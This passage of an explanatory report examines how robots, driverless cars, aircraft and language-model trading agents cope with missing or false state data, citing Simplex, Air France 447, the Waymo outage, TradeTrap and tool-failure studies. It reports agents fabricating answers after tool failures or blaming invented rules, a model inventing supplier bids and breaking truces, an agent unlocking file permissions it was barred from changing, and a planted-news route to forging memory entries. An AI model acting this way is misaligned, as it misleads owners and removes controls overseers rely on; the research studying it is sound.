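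Chepuri and Srivastava's results are useful evidence about false instructions but provide little evidence about state loss, because they report no trial in which the robot's state information went stale during a mission or the robot used an emergency action. They also tested symbolic plans and have not yet connected the check to a full robot simulator.

One early error involved an action much like those on the emergency list. The mission allowed the robot to return to its base, but the operator intended this only for when its battery was low. Nobody had encoded that condition, so the check accepted an unnecessary return. After the researchers added the condition, the check rejected the same action.

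The added condition makes the return depend on a battery reading. If that reading goes stale and the check fails closed, a robot with a nearly empty battery can't go home. If the check fails open, an attacker who blocks the reading can send the robot home at will. Returning also requires a position, and Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that a robot in Room 103 whose position estimate is Room 101 can pass a correct check in the wrong place. Stopping needs less information but isn't safe for every robot. Asking for help requires a working connection but no knowledge of the robot's state, so it is the only action on the list that a designer can safely allow without checking that state.

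## Reduced operation and transfer of control

When some of an agent's data becomes unreliable, the agent can sometimes keep operating within tighter limits, switch to a simpler controller or hand over control to a person. An aircraft in flight has to use one of these options because it cannot stop. Other machines can stop, but stopping may put someone else at risk, as when a driverless car blocks an ambulance.

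### Doing less within stated limits

Suppose a car loses its long-range radar, and its other sensors can confirm only 30 metres of clear road. An instruction to "drive more slowly" is too vague, because the safe speed depends on that distance. Under the planning cycle and braking assumed earlier, the car could drive at about 110 km/h with 100 metres of clear road, but at 59 km/h with 30 metres. If rain reduces the deceleration it can count on from 5 to 3 metres per second squared, the 30-metre limit drops to 46 km/h. A car at that speed is a hazard on a motorway, so the reduced mode also has to restrict where the car may drive.

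The normal limits are unsuitable for reduced operation because the designer chose them for an agent with all its data. Suppose a trading agent may hold 20 contracts because it receives a new price every minute. Its main feed fails, and the backup supplies a price every 25 minutes. Typical price changes grow with the square root of time, so the change between readings is five times as large. The agent has to cut its limit to 4 contracts to keep the same risk between readings. If the limit stays at 20, the agent can take five times the intended risk and its orders will still pass every check.

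A reduced mode also needs a time limit, because the agent often has no spare sensor left. If a car's remaining sensor fails once in 10,000 hours on average, the chance that it fails during a ten-minute drive to a safe stopping place is one in 60,000. If the operator keeps the car in service for 100 hours until a mechanic is free, the chance is about one in 100.

The designer must also find every function that depends on the lost data. For example, a drone without satellite positioning may be unable to stay out of forbidden airspace. If the boundary check keeps using the last known position, it will allow every movement.

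*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a robot controller with a reduced mode. Normally, a planner proposes up to 16 short movements and a learned model ranks them by predicted progress and risk. A separate program, the shield, rejects any movement that breaks fixed limits, such as those on collisions, joint angles and balance. The learned model can run on a nearby server. If its latest ranking is more than 300 milliseconds old, or the connection fails, the robot chooses a movement without the ranking, but the shield still checks it. In simulation, the robot completed 62% of its tasks with the ranking and 55% without it, with little difference in collisions.

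People can also impose a reduced mode on a whole fleet. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways after a string of incidents, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Waymo then stopped using interstate highways nationwide. Such a limit is easy to enforce because a car needs only its position and a map to comply.

### The Simplex architecture

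If the controller itself may be at fault, tighter limits are not enough and another controller has to take over. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a way to arrange this, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It lets engineers use a complex controller that they can't fully verify, provided that a simple, verified one can still rescue the machine. In each control cycle:

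1. The main controller, which may be a neural network, computes a command.
2. The simple controller computes its own command. Engineers have worked out in advance the set of states from which it can bring the machine back to safety, called the recovery region.
3. A monitor predicts the state to which the main controller's command would lead. If that state is inside the recovery region, the monitor lets the command through.
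4. If the state is outside the region, the monitor uses the simple controller's command instead. It can return control to the main controller once the machine is well inside the region again.

The monitor has to switch well before the machine reaches a dangerous state. Take the earlier machine that moves away from 0 by itself,

x' = 1.2x + u,

and suppose that the command u must lie between −2 and 2 and that the machine breaks if x goes beyond 15 in either direction. At x = 10, the strongest correction gives 12 − 2 = 10, so the controller can only hold the machine where it is. At x = 11, the strongest correction gives 11.2, and the machine keeps moving away. The recovery region therefore ends at 10, although the machine breaks only at 15. At x = 8, the monitor allows a command of −1, which leads to 8.6, but rejects +1, which leads to 10.6.

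For a trading agent, the simple controller could cancel open orders and close the position with reduce-only orders. If this controller can sell 50 contracts a minute at a tolerable price, and the owner accepts four minutes of exposure, the monitor must switch to it before the position exceeds 200 contracts. A better fallback has a larger recovery region, which gives the main controller more freedom.

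Zhong and colleagues apply the same idea to robots, using a shield that rejects a movement unless the robot could still carry out a verified braking manoeuvre afterwards.

### When the monitor and the fallback use the same data

Simplex protects against a faulty main controller, but it assumes that the monitor and the simple controller receive the true state. Suppose the simple controller is in charge in the example, and the sensor freezes when the machine is at 3. The controller sends −2, the strongest push towards 0. The machine passes 0 on the second step, but the reading is still 3, so the controller keeps sending −2. On the sixth step the machine reaches −10.9, outside the recovery region, and on the seventh it passes −15 and breaks. The monitor reads the same sensor, so in every cycle it predicts a next state of 1.6 and raises no alarm.

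The monitor can allow for error in a reading if the designer knows the largest possible error. If a reading may be off by 1 in either direction, the prediction may be off by 1.2, so the monitor should accept only predictions between −8.8 and 8.8. A margin like this cannot protect against a frozen sensor, because the sensor's error can grow without limit.

The monitor and the fallback therefore need a data source that does not fail with the main one. The "Blind Safe Stop" described earlier meets this requirement when external positioning is lost, because it uses only wheel-speed and steering sensors. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that redundant parts may share software, communications, calibration or a power supply, so putting the fallback on a second computer is not enough. In trading, the monitor should read the exchange's record over its own connection instead of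 relying on the agent's ledger.

The robot shield has a similar weakness. It depends on a map of occupied space that the robot builds from its sensors, though not on the learned model. If the depth sensor misses a glass door, the shield may approve a movement through it, and the robot may also hit the glass while braking. Zhong and colleagues exclude such cases from their guarantee. Even with the shield checking every movement, the robot collided in 3% of simulated trials.

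### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, ice crystals had obstructed the probes that measure airspeed, and the measured speeds became inconsistent.

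The flight computers also switched to a reduced mode called alternate law, which no longer stopped the pilots from stalling the aircraft. The switch followed the principle of dropping functions that depend on doubtful data, but it meant the crew took over just after the aircraft had lost this protection.

The captain had left the cockpit for a rest about ten minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in charge. The times below come from the BEA's account of the flight.

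| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The co-pilot flying the aircraft took the controls and raised the nose. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot said "we've lost the speeds". |
| 31 seconds | The left display became correct again, at 223 knots. The standby display was still wrong. |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning began. The co-pilot continued to raise the nose. |
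| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agreed, at 185 knots. |
| 97 seconds | The captain returned. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ended. |

The displays agreed again after about a minute, but the crew did not regain an accurate understanding of what the aircraft was doing. They could have held a known nose angle and engine thrust, a fallback that does not require airspeed. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed during the previous training season, but the BEA found that the crew did not connect the loss of speed information with the appropriate procedure. A fallback that uses independent data helps only if the person in control recognises when to use it.

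The stall warning added to the confusion. It stopped just after the captain returned, when the speed readings became invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. About half a minute later the co-pilot pushed the nose down. The readings became valid again and the warning restarted, so the correct action appeared to make matters worse. Designers can reduce this risk by using different signals for "no danger detected" and "unable to check".

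It was also briefly unclear who was flying. Just before the captain returned, the second co-pilot took control without a clear handover, and the first took it back almost at once without announcing it. A trading agent and its owner could create the same problem if each tried to close a position without knowing the other was doing so. The agent should stop sending orders before the owner starts, and the owner should confirm the takeover.

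A useful handover message describes the state as well as raising an alarm. In the running example, the agent might report that it sent "sell 10" at 02:14 and received no reply, that the last confirmed position was 10, and that the latest price is 40 seconds old. The owner could then start by checking the exchange's record. Reading the message takes time, so the agent or its fallback has to keep the situation from getting worse until someone takes over.

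### The San Francisco power cut

Air France 447 shows how hard it can be for people to take over one machine. On 20 December 2025, Waymo's remote staff had to handle requests from many cars at once after a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that a car may also ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, a precaution dating from the service's early days. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but also sent a "concentrated spike" of requests.

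Waymo (2026) said in a filing to California's utilities regulator that some signals had been dark since noon without causing its cars notable difficulty. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal and replies slowed. A car that has asked for confirmation waits for an answer, so some cars stayed at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

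Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the rest. Waymo notes that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it appears to have confused stops with cars.

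Remote staff who are idle three-quarters of the time on a normal day can still be overwhelmed when requests have a common cause. In an invented example, staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If an outage raises the number to 45, the queue grows by 5 a minute. After 55 minutes, 275 cars are waiting and a new request takes about seven minutes to reach the front.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how stopped Waymo cars affected emergency services. One car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed firefighters at two fires. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The agency received the most reports of blocked roads and other incidents between 6 and 8 p.m. Waymo had already suspended its service by then, which stopped new rides but did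 not clear the cars already in the road.

Some of the cars were also blocking one another, according to an article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that cited pictures of the outage. Staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each request separately.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waymo could have suspended the service earlier. But the cars' design also contributed, because each car depended on a reply and Waymo's account mentions no fallback for slow replies. A car could, for example, pull over after 30 seconds without an answer if it has room.

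Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, who wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Extra staff would help, but a company would need a great many to handle its busiest hour. To reduce the number of requests, Waymo now receives an alert when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, and it can mark an area as having a power cut so that cars there send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March, the company declined to disclose how many cars it has for each remote operator, so outsiders can't estimate how large a surge its staff could handle.

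### Other fleet stoppages in 2026

More than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that police blamed a "system malfunction" and had no reports of injuries. Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out. One passenger's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came.

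Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggested that a problem with cloud communications or the software triggered a "safe stop" in the cars. If so, the designers chose a response that might be reasonable for one car but was dangerous for a whole fleet on a fast road. China later suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

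In July, Waymo cars stuck in holiday traffic in San Francisco ran out of battery while idling and blocked the road for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). A car uses energy while it waits in traffic or for remote help, so it should leave the road while it still has enough charge to do so.

### Fallbacks in a fixed order

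A designer can combine several responses in an ordered list. Zhong and colleagues use one when the shield rejects every movement that the planner has proposed:

1. **Stop**, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance for that type of robot.
2. **Recover**, by reversing to the most recent state from which the robot had an acceptable movement.
3. **Replan**, by proposing more movements, with more variety and a shorter time horizon.
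4. **Escalate**, by asking a person to take remote control and saving the sensor data for later analysis.

According to the paper, the robot works through the list until one step succeeds. Taken literally, this means the robot would never get past the first step, because the researchers assume that a safe stop is always available. The later steps make more sense as ways to get the robot moving again after it has stopped.

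The researchers tested the system in simulation on ten tasks, with 600 trials for each version. The table shows the share of trials with each result.

| Version | Task completed | Collision | Robot stuck | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking or shield | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| Ranking and shield | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
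| Random choice with shield | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |

The shield greatly reduced collisions, but on its own it left the robot stuck more often. Adding the ranking to the shield raised the completion rate by 7 percentage points, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. The full system's 3-point lead over ranking alone could easily be due to chance, as the researchers acknowledge. No version used the same steps in a different order, so the trials did not test the order of the list.

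Zhong and colleagues argue that developers should report how often a robot uses its fallbacks alongside its collision rate. Otherwise a robot could appear excellent because it hardly ever moves. For example, random choice with the shield caused fewer collisions than ranking alone but completed only 31% of tasks. They also call for separate figures for each step of the list, though they report only a combined figure.

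The San Francisco stoppages support their argument, since a count of collisions would not have revealed the delayed ambulance. Waymo initially claimed that its data on stoppages were confidential, then released the totals for that day. The city has asked the regulator to make the number, duration and location of such stops public. A two-minute stop and an hour-long one count equally in a total, which also doesn't show whether 100 stops were spread over a month or happened in the same hour, which is far more disruptive.

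### When stopping should not come first

Stopping first suits many robot arms and slow delivery robots. It is less suitable for a humanoid, because the stop must work from every state in which the robot operates, and the humanoid that Sun and colleagues tested had no such stop. An aircraft cannot use the list and needs a different order, such as holding a known nose angle and thrust, then identifying the faulty data, then diverting to an airport.

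The list also depends on the robot's information still being good. The robot starts the list when the shield rejects every movement, but a shield with an outdated map may accept a dangerous movement, so the list never starts. If the robot stops because it has lost state information, reversing and replanning may be unsafe, since both rely on that information. The path behind it may no longer be clear, and the Cruise collision showed the danger of moving again without knowing who is nearby. For a trading agent, reversing would mean undoing its last order, which could create a new position if that order never filled. In these cases the agent should skip from the first step to the last, unless it can first re-establish its state.

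A machine could notify staff as soon as it starts a fallback, and request a decision only if it cannot continue safely by itself. Contacting staff only after all other options have failed can waste time, especially if the machine can stay safe for only a few seconds. But requesting a decision at every stop would create the kind of queue that formed in San Francisco. With early notices, staff would see a sudden rise in fallbacks before the requests built up, and could answer the most urgent requests first.

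## How language-model agents behave with missing or false state

An agent built on a language model keeps much of its local state as text, whereas a driverless car or a conventional trading program keeps its state in fields that a programmer has defined, such as speed, position or the time of the last update. The model makes each decision from its context window, which holds its instructions, earlier messages and the results of any tools it has used. A tool is a function outside the model, such as one that fetches a price or places an order.

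A line such as "position: 10 contracts" in a language model's context doesn't show when the figure was recorded or where it came from unless someone adds that information. When a conventional program reads a new position, it overwrites the old one, but a context window usually keeps both. After a sale, the context may contain the earlier holding, the sell order and the confirmation, and the model has to infer the current position from all three. If the software summarises a long context, the summary may leave out the times of these events.

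The model's own output also goes into this text. In the running example, the agent might write "the sale has probably filled" while it waits for a reply. A few steps later, the model may treat that guess as a reading. The agent's owner can't tell guesses from readings either, because the model can write "you hold 10 contracts" whether or not it has data to support it.

### TradeTrap: agents with false positions

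In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested what trading agents do when their recorded positions are false. They replayed US share prices from 1 to 31 October for about 100 companies in the NASDAQ-100 index, and each agent started with $5,000 and no shares. They used adaptive agents, in which the model chooses which tools to use and when, and procedural agents, which follow a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order.

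In the test closest to state loss, the researchers altered only the holding that an agent received when it requested its position. The true trades remained in a separate file.

The adaptive agent always received a holding of zero for one stock, so it kept buying more. The procedural agent always received the same positive holding, so it kept selling shares it no longer had. Because the simulation allowed short selling, the procedural agent's short position grew while the market rose.

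| Measure | Adaptive, true position | Adaptive, always shown zero | Procedural, true position | Procedural, always shown a holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return for the month | 7.81% | 9.83% | 0.91% | −61.02% |
| Largest fall from a peak | 2.33% | 3.12% | 1.59% | 91.97% |
| Average size of positions relative to capital | 75% | 88% | 21% | 647% |
| Largest share in one stock | 39% | 63% | 19% | 100% |

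Both agents had lost the feedback that would have ended their trading. Suppose an agent wants to hold 10 shares and orders the difference between 10 and its reported holding. If the reports are accurate, it buys 10 and stops. If the reported holding is always 0, it buys another 10 at every decision. Knight Capital's router failed in much the same way, because it could send orders but not detect that they had filled.

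The adaptive agent's return went up because it kept buying a stock in a rising market. An owner who looked only at profit would have mistaken the fault for an improvement. The procedural agent ended with a little over $1,900, although cash from short sales had increased its reported cash balance. A real broker would probably have closed its position much earlier for lack of margin.

Yan and colleagues conclude that procedural agents are especially vulnerable to corrupted state because their fixed logic uses it without checking it. One of their tests can't support this comparison because the two agents received opposite errors about their holdings. In a rising market, an agent wrongly told that it holds nothing buys more and profits, while one wrongly told that it has a holding sells short and loses money. In another test, both types received the same kind of error, made-up trades added to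 their stored records at intervals. The adaptive agent's return fell more, from 7.81% to 1.88%, while the procedural agent's fell from 0.99% to −0.17%.

In a further test, the researchers replaced an agent's price and news tools with fake ones but did not tamper with its holdings. The agent still lost track of what it held. On 22 October, the fake prices showed Microsoft and Apple down by about 60%, and the agent spent 78% of its cash on 5 Microsoft shares and 9 Apple shares. The next day the fake prices rebounded and it sold everything. On 24 October its reasoning still included the 9 Apple shares, and it decided to do nothing. Yan and colleagues attribute the mistake to the rapid swings in the data. One case can't establish the cause, but an agent could make this mistake when its context contains both the purchase and the sale.

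Ordinary code could have caught all three errors. A holding should equal the previous holding plus the shares bought since then, minus the shares sold. In the tampered runs, the reported figure failed this test after the first trade. The check has to take the trades from the exchange's record, because a program that used the altered figures throughout would find no mismatch.

The backtest covers one month and leaves out trading costs, and its tables give a single figure for each condition. The tampering was also deliberate and constant, whereas a reading that lags by a few seconds would cause extra orders only until it caught up. The 61% loss therefore illustrates how far an error can grow when nothing interrupts it, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

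### When a tool fails by accident

Most state loss is not caused by an attacker. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, small databases and a local web server, and set one tool to fail in each run. Every task could still be solved another way. Across 2,100 runs, the agents gave a correct answer in 46%. In 37%, they reported that they could not get the data or gave no result. In 17%, they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, which the researchers call fabrication.

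DeepSeek-V4 did best, with 68% correct and 5.5% fabricated. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had 19% correct and 26% fabricated. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so skill at recovering did not guarantee honesty. The type of failure explained more of the variation in fabrication than the choice of model did.

| Failure | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure or no result |
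|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Corrupted output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total for all rows. The true total was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues kept the point of failure fixed and changed only the tool's reply, to separate the effect of the reply's content from that of the failure type. Misleading partial data led to fabrication in 35% of runs, compared with 16% for a plain statement that the data were unavailable.

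A trading agent could encounter the same fault when it requests its positions. If the broker's reply contains only the first page of a long list and the oil contract is on the second, the agent may conclude that it holds no oil and buy more. An ordinary software limit would then have produced the same false zero as in TradeTrap.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested more directly whether an explicit error status matters when a tool fails. They asked for exact values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made every tool reply unusable. Some replies had the status "error". Others had the status "ok", but the value was missing, unreadable or out of date. They counted an answer as dishonest if the agent stated a value anyway, or refused and blamed an invented rule.

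Under a typical set of instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest answers when the tool returned the status "error". When the status was "ok" and the model had to infer the failure, it answered dishonestly in 45% of cases with a blanked-out value, 23% with a corrupted value and 19% with stale data.

Sethi and colleagues found that cut-off data were the least harmful of these silent failures, at 3.5%, but Kaynar and colleagues found they were the most harmful. The results probably differ because of what remained after the cut. Sethi and colleagues removed the requested value itself, so the agent had nothing to report, whereas an agent given half a sales table can still report an incorrect total.

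### Cheap remedies and their limits

Sethi and colleagues cut the rate of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9% on the same 688 questions by adding a short passage to the instructions. The passage lists what counts as a failure and requires the model to begin with a status line that marks the retrieval as OK or FAILED. Instructions to verify the data, without a named failure state, reduced the rate only to between 4.5% and 6.5%. The status line gives the model a permitted alternative to answering, much as the "unknown" value does in the train door controller. None of the nine widely used agent frameworks the researchers examined specifies what a model should do when a tool fails.

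A program can read the status line and block an order that depends on failed data. But the benchmark contains no usable replies, so its results do not show how often the line would make a model reject good data. The main results also come from one older, inexpensive model. With the instructions from CrewAI, one of the frameworks, the rate fell from 28% to 6%, which is still high for an agent that handles money.

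Kaynar and colleagues tried a simpler instruction, which told agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value. Fabrication fell from 17% to 14% overall but not when data was partial, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent can't report missing data it hasn't detected. Written reasoning before each action helped more, as fabrication rose from 17% to 26% when the researchers removed it.

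Both experiments suggest a remedy outside the model. The software that calls a tool could check the reply for its age, its required fields and the expected number of rows, and report any silent failure to the model as an error. Sethi and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. It should work well for a missing field or an old timestamp. For partial data, the software needs to know how much to expect, for example from a count that the broker sends with each list of positions.

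### Acting first and noticing later

An agent can report a problem honestly but too late to prevent harm. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents asked to cancel a flight and rebook the traveller on the next one. Some cancelled the flight before finding that the next one had no suitable seat, and only then reported the problem, which left the traveller with no booking.

One benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ only in one change that makes it wrong to act on the second, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or two records that disagree. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts on the first task and refuses or asks for clarification on the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't score above 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 models scored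 below 50%.

The tests covered models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer models may do better. But Liu and colleagues found that the ability to hold back was largely independent of the ability to complete tasks, so improving one may not improve the other. The score also covers eight kinds of problem, several of which, such as ambiguous requests, don't involve state loss.

A designer can prevent some of these failures with code that makes the agent complete every check a task needs before its first irreversible action. For a hedge, the agent would have to confirm that it can trade both halves before it closes either.

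### Vending-Bench and longer runs

State errors have more time to build up in longer tasks. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had language models run a simulated vending machine. Each step was simple, but performance often deteriorated over long runs. Some agents assumed that an order had arrived because its expected delivery date had come, tried to stock goods that had not arrived, and eventually tried to close the business.

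Later models can keep such a business going for much longer. The successor test by the testing company Andon Labs lasts a simulated year and adds difficulties such as adversarial suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 earned far more than its rivals. This summer, three models competed with a machine each, and Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

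Progress has been uneven. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Claude models but showed none of their deceptive behaviour. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the deception returned with Opus 5, which made up supplier bids and broke truces.

These results suggest that recent models can track stock, orders and cash well enough to make money over a simulated year. They are weaker evidence about individual errors, because an agent can make many errors and still profit, as the adaptive agent in TradeTrap did. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark with several vending sites, similarly notes that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

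The competition also shows how one agent can leave another with false information. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. A rival that still had the agreement in its context would have set its own prices on the false assumption that GPT-5.6 Sol was keeping to the minimum.

### What published trading designs leave to the model

If models sometimes act on false state, a trading system needs limits that work without the model. Wang and Saxena looked for such limits in 15 published trading-agent designs and in the official code released for seven of them. None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model, and none of the seven releases enforces a loss or position limit outside the model.

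Some trading agents include or describe something that resembles a loss limit. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is a figure the model writes into its report. FinAgent's code includes a stop-loss strategy that the program never calls. QuantAgent's paper describes a stop-loss and a separate risk-monitoring agent, but its release contains neither.

The model can take a long time to respond. At the four-minute pace of TradingAgents, an agent deciding whether to halt would base its answer on prices that were already four minutes old.

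The audit also found that four of the seven releases save memories or documents to disk and reuse them without checking their content. TradingAgents keeps a log of past decisions and marks the start of each entry with a separator that the model can reproduce. A planted news item could therefore lead the model to write what looks like an extra entry, and later runs would treat the forged decision as one the agent had made.

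These are research prototypes. None of the releases contains code that sends orders to a broker, so a missing limit cannot cause trading losses until someone adds that connection, and a careful developer would add limits too. A paper may also leave out a control that a working system has. Wang and Saxena used a language model to rate the code in three separate runs and confirmed the most important points with a text search. The runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings. The audit is good evidence of what a developer inherits by copying these designs, but it does not cover the agents that brokers now offer to customers.

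### Recomputing the authority to act

An agent usually receives permission once and keeps it. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes that software instead use current evidence to work out an agent's authority again before every action. Authority here means permission to take one particular action at one moment.

Each action has a set of facts that the permission depends on. The software can evaluate the permission only if three conditions hold:

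1. Each fact is available, and its uncertainty is below a set threshold.
2. Everything that those facts depend on is available as well.
3. The facts do not contradict one another.

If the conditions hold, the software executes the action when the rules allow it and denies it when they forbid it. If any condition fails, the software halts, tries to obtain the missing information and evaluates the action again. In Fernandez's example, a money transfer depends on the account's status, a transaction limit and a risk indicator, and the uncertainty threshold is 0.2. The transfer goes ahead if the risk indicator's uncertainty is 0.1 and halts if it is 0.35.

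Separating "halt" from "deny" is useful because they call for different next steps. Suppose the trading agent tries to send "sell 10" as an ordinary order. If its position is known to be 0, the software should deny the order, and the agent should abandon it. If the reply to an earlier sale is missing, the order may still be right, so the software should halt and query the exchange before deciding.

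Fernandez supports the proposal with definitions, proofs and the worked example. He proves that no action goes ahead without current authority, but this follows almost directly from the procedure, which has no other route to execution. He also proves that the agent will eventually get a decision, provided the missing facts become available for long enough. He reports no experiments and leaves tests in real systems to future work.

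The proofs do not establish that the uncertainty figures are right, because the procedure takes them as an input. A holding wrongly recorded as zero, with low uncertainty, would pass the first condition. The third condition would catch the error only if the designer had included the comparison with past trades. Fernandez acknowledges that someone has to specify the right facts and that an agent may stay halted indefinitely.

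Halts could also be frequent. If each action depends on ten facts, and each fact is available 99% of the time, independently of the others, the agent will halt on about one action in ten. Fernandez's claim that halting is always preferable to acting without authority in safety-critical systems is too strong for an aircraft in flight or a trader who has completed only half of a hedge. A designer could require fewer facts for exits than for other actions, and the fewest for reduce-only orders.

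An O'Reilly article describes a more practical version, which its author developed while building a trading system. The model works from a timestamped snapshot of the market and the account, and it can only propose orders. A separate program holds the account keys. Just before sending an order, this program compares the snapshot with current data and cancels the order if the snapshot is more than 30 seconds old, the price has moved by more than 2%, or the position has changed at all. It also rejects any order above $50,000, whatever reason the model gives.

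The article gives no measured results, and its example settings would not suit every agent. Under those settings, TradingAgents would never trade, because its snapshots would always be too old by the time it decided. The design also blocks proposals in which the model's stated confidence is below 85%. That check is probably weak, because in the tests by Sethi and colleagues, only one of 5,111 answers gave a value with a warning that it might be unreliable.

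### Rules outside the model or judgement inside it

The case for leaving the decision to the model is that it can respond to problems nobody wrote a rule for. Wang and Saxena gave three models hoaxes that had once moved real markets. For a false 2013 tweet about the US president and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, GPT-5.6 Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions and noted in 307 of its replies that the news needed confirmation. A rule based on prices and positions could not have flagged the news as unconfirmed.

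The same experiment shows that such judgement can be unreliable. Luna and the other two models sold every time after a fake press release. Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original 2013 hoax tweet did, and in 96% when it said "the President". Gemini had apparently learned about the 2013 hoax in training, which would not help it with a new one.

Adding a second model does not automatically prevent fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues first asked a stronger model to reject fabricated answers, but it rejected correct answers 39 times and wrong ones 46 times. They then used code to check whether the main figures in an answer appeared in any tool's output and to recalculate totals, and used a model only to check whether the agent had answered the right question. Together with step-by-step supervision by the stronger model, these checks cut fabrication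 from 17% to 11% and raised correct answers from 46% to 56%. Leaving the model out of the final check raised fabrication to 13%.

None of this helped much with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38% to 32%. A total computed from half the rows is correct for those rows, and the code had no other source to check it against. Rules outside the model have the same weakness as any monitor that shares its data with the controller. A position limit would have stopped both tampered agents in TradeTrap if it had used the true record of trades, but it would have approved every order if it had used the altered holdings.

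Rules are clearly faster than models. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, shortening the models' decision cycle from four minutes to one made the outside crash deeper, except when the freeze and limits were on. But rules can halt trading when nothing is wrong, while a model may be able to tell a data fault from a busy market. The model can make that judgement after the halt, when a slow or mistaken answer does less harm.

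The agent also must not be able to change its limits. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they removed this restriction, DeepSeek's success rate on tasks with a locked file rose from 10% to 82%, because it could unlock the file itself. They counted this as successful recovery. In a brokerage account, the lock might be the safety control, and an agent that treats every refusal as a fault to repair would remove it.

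A reasonable division is for code to enforce the rules it can check against the authoritative state, such as those on the age of a price, the size of a position and the result of the last order. The model can request a halt when it detects something the rules do not cover, but it should not be able to cancel one. Designers would still need to measure how often it requests halts, since an agent that halts at every unusual headline could leave its owner's positions unattended for much of the day.

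## Restarting after state has been lost

A halted agent usually starts again when its data return, but fresh data may not show what happened during the gap. Suppose the agent in the running example reconnects after ten minutes. New prices arrive within a second, but they don't show whether "sell 10" filled, whether a timer at the exchange cancelled the agent's stop order, or whether the owner closed the position by hand. A backup copy of the agent may also have started during the outage and still be trading the same account.

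Loading a saved copy of the agent's memory doesn't answer these questions either. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a saved list of employees who may receive confidential documents. If someone leaves the company after the save, the restored agent can still send them the next document. The paper found no general mechanism that makes an agent recheck all outside facts when it restores a saved state, partly because other organisations' servers often hold them.

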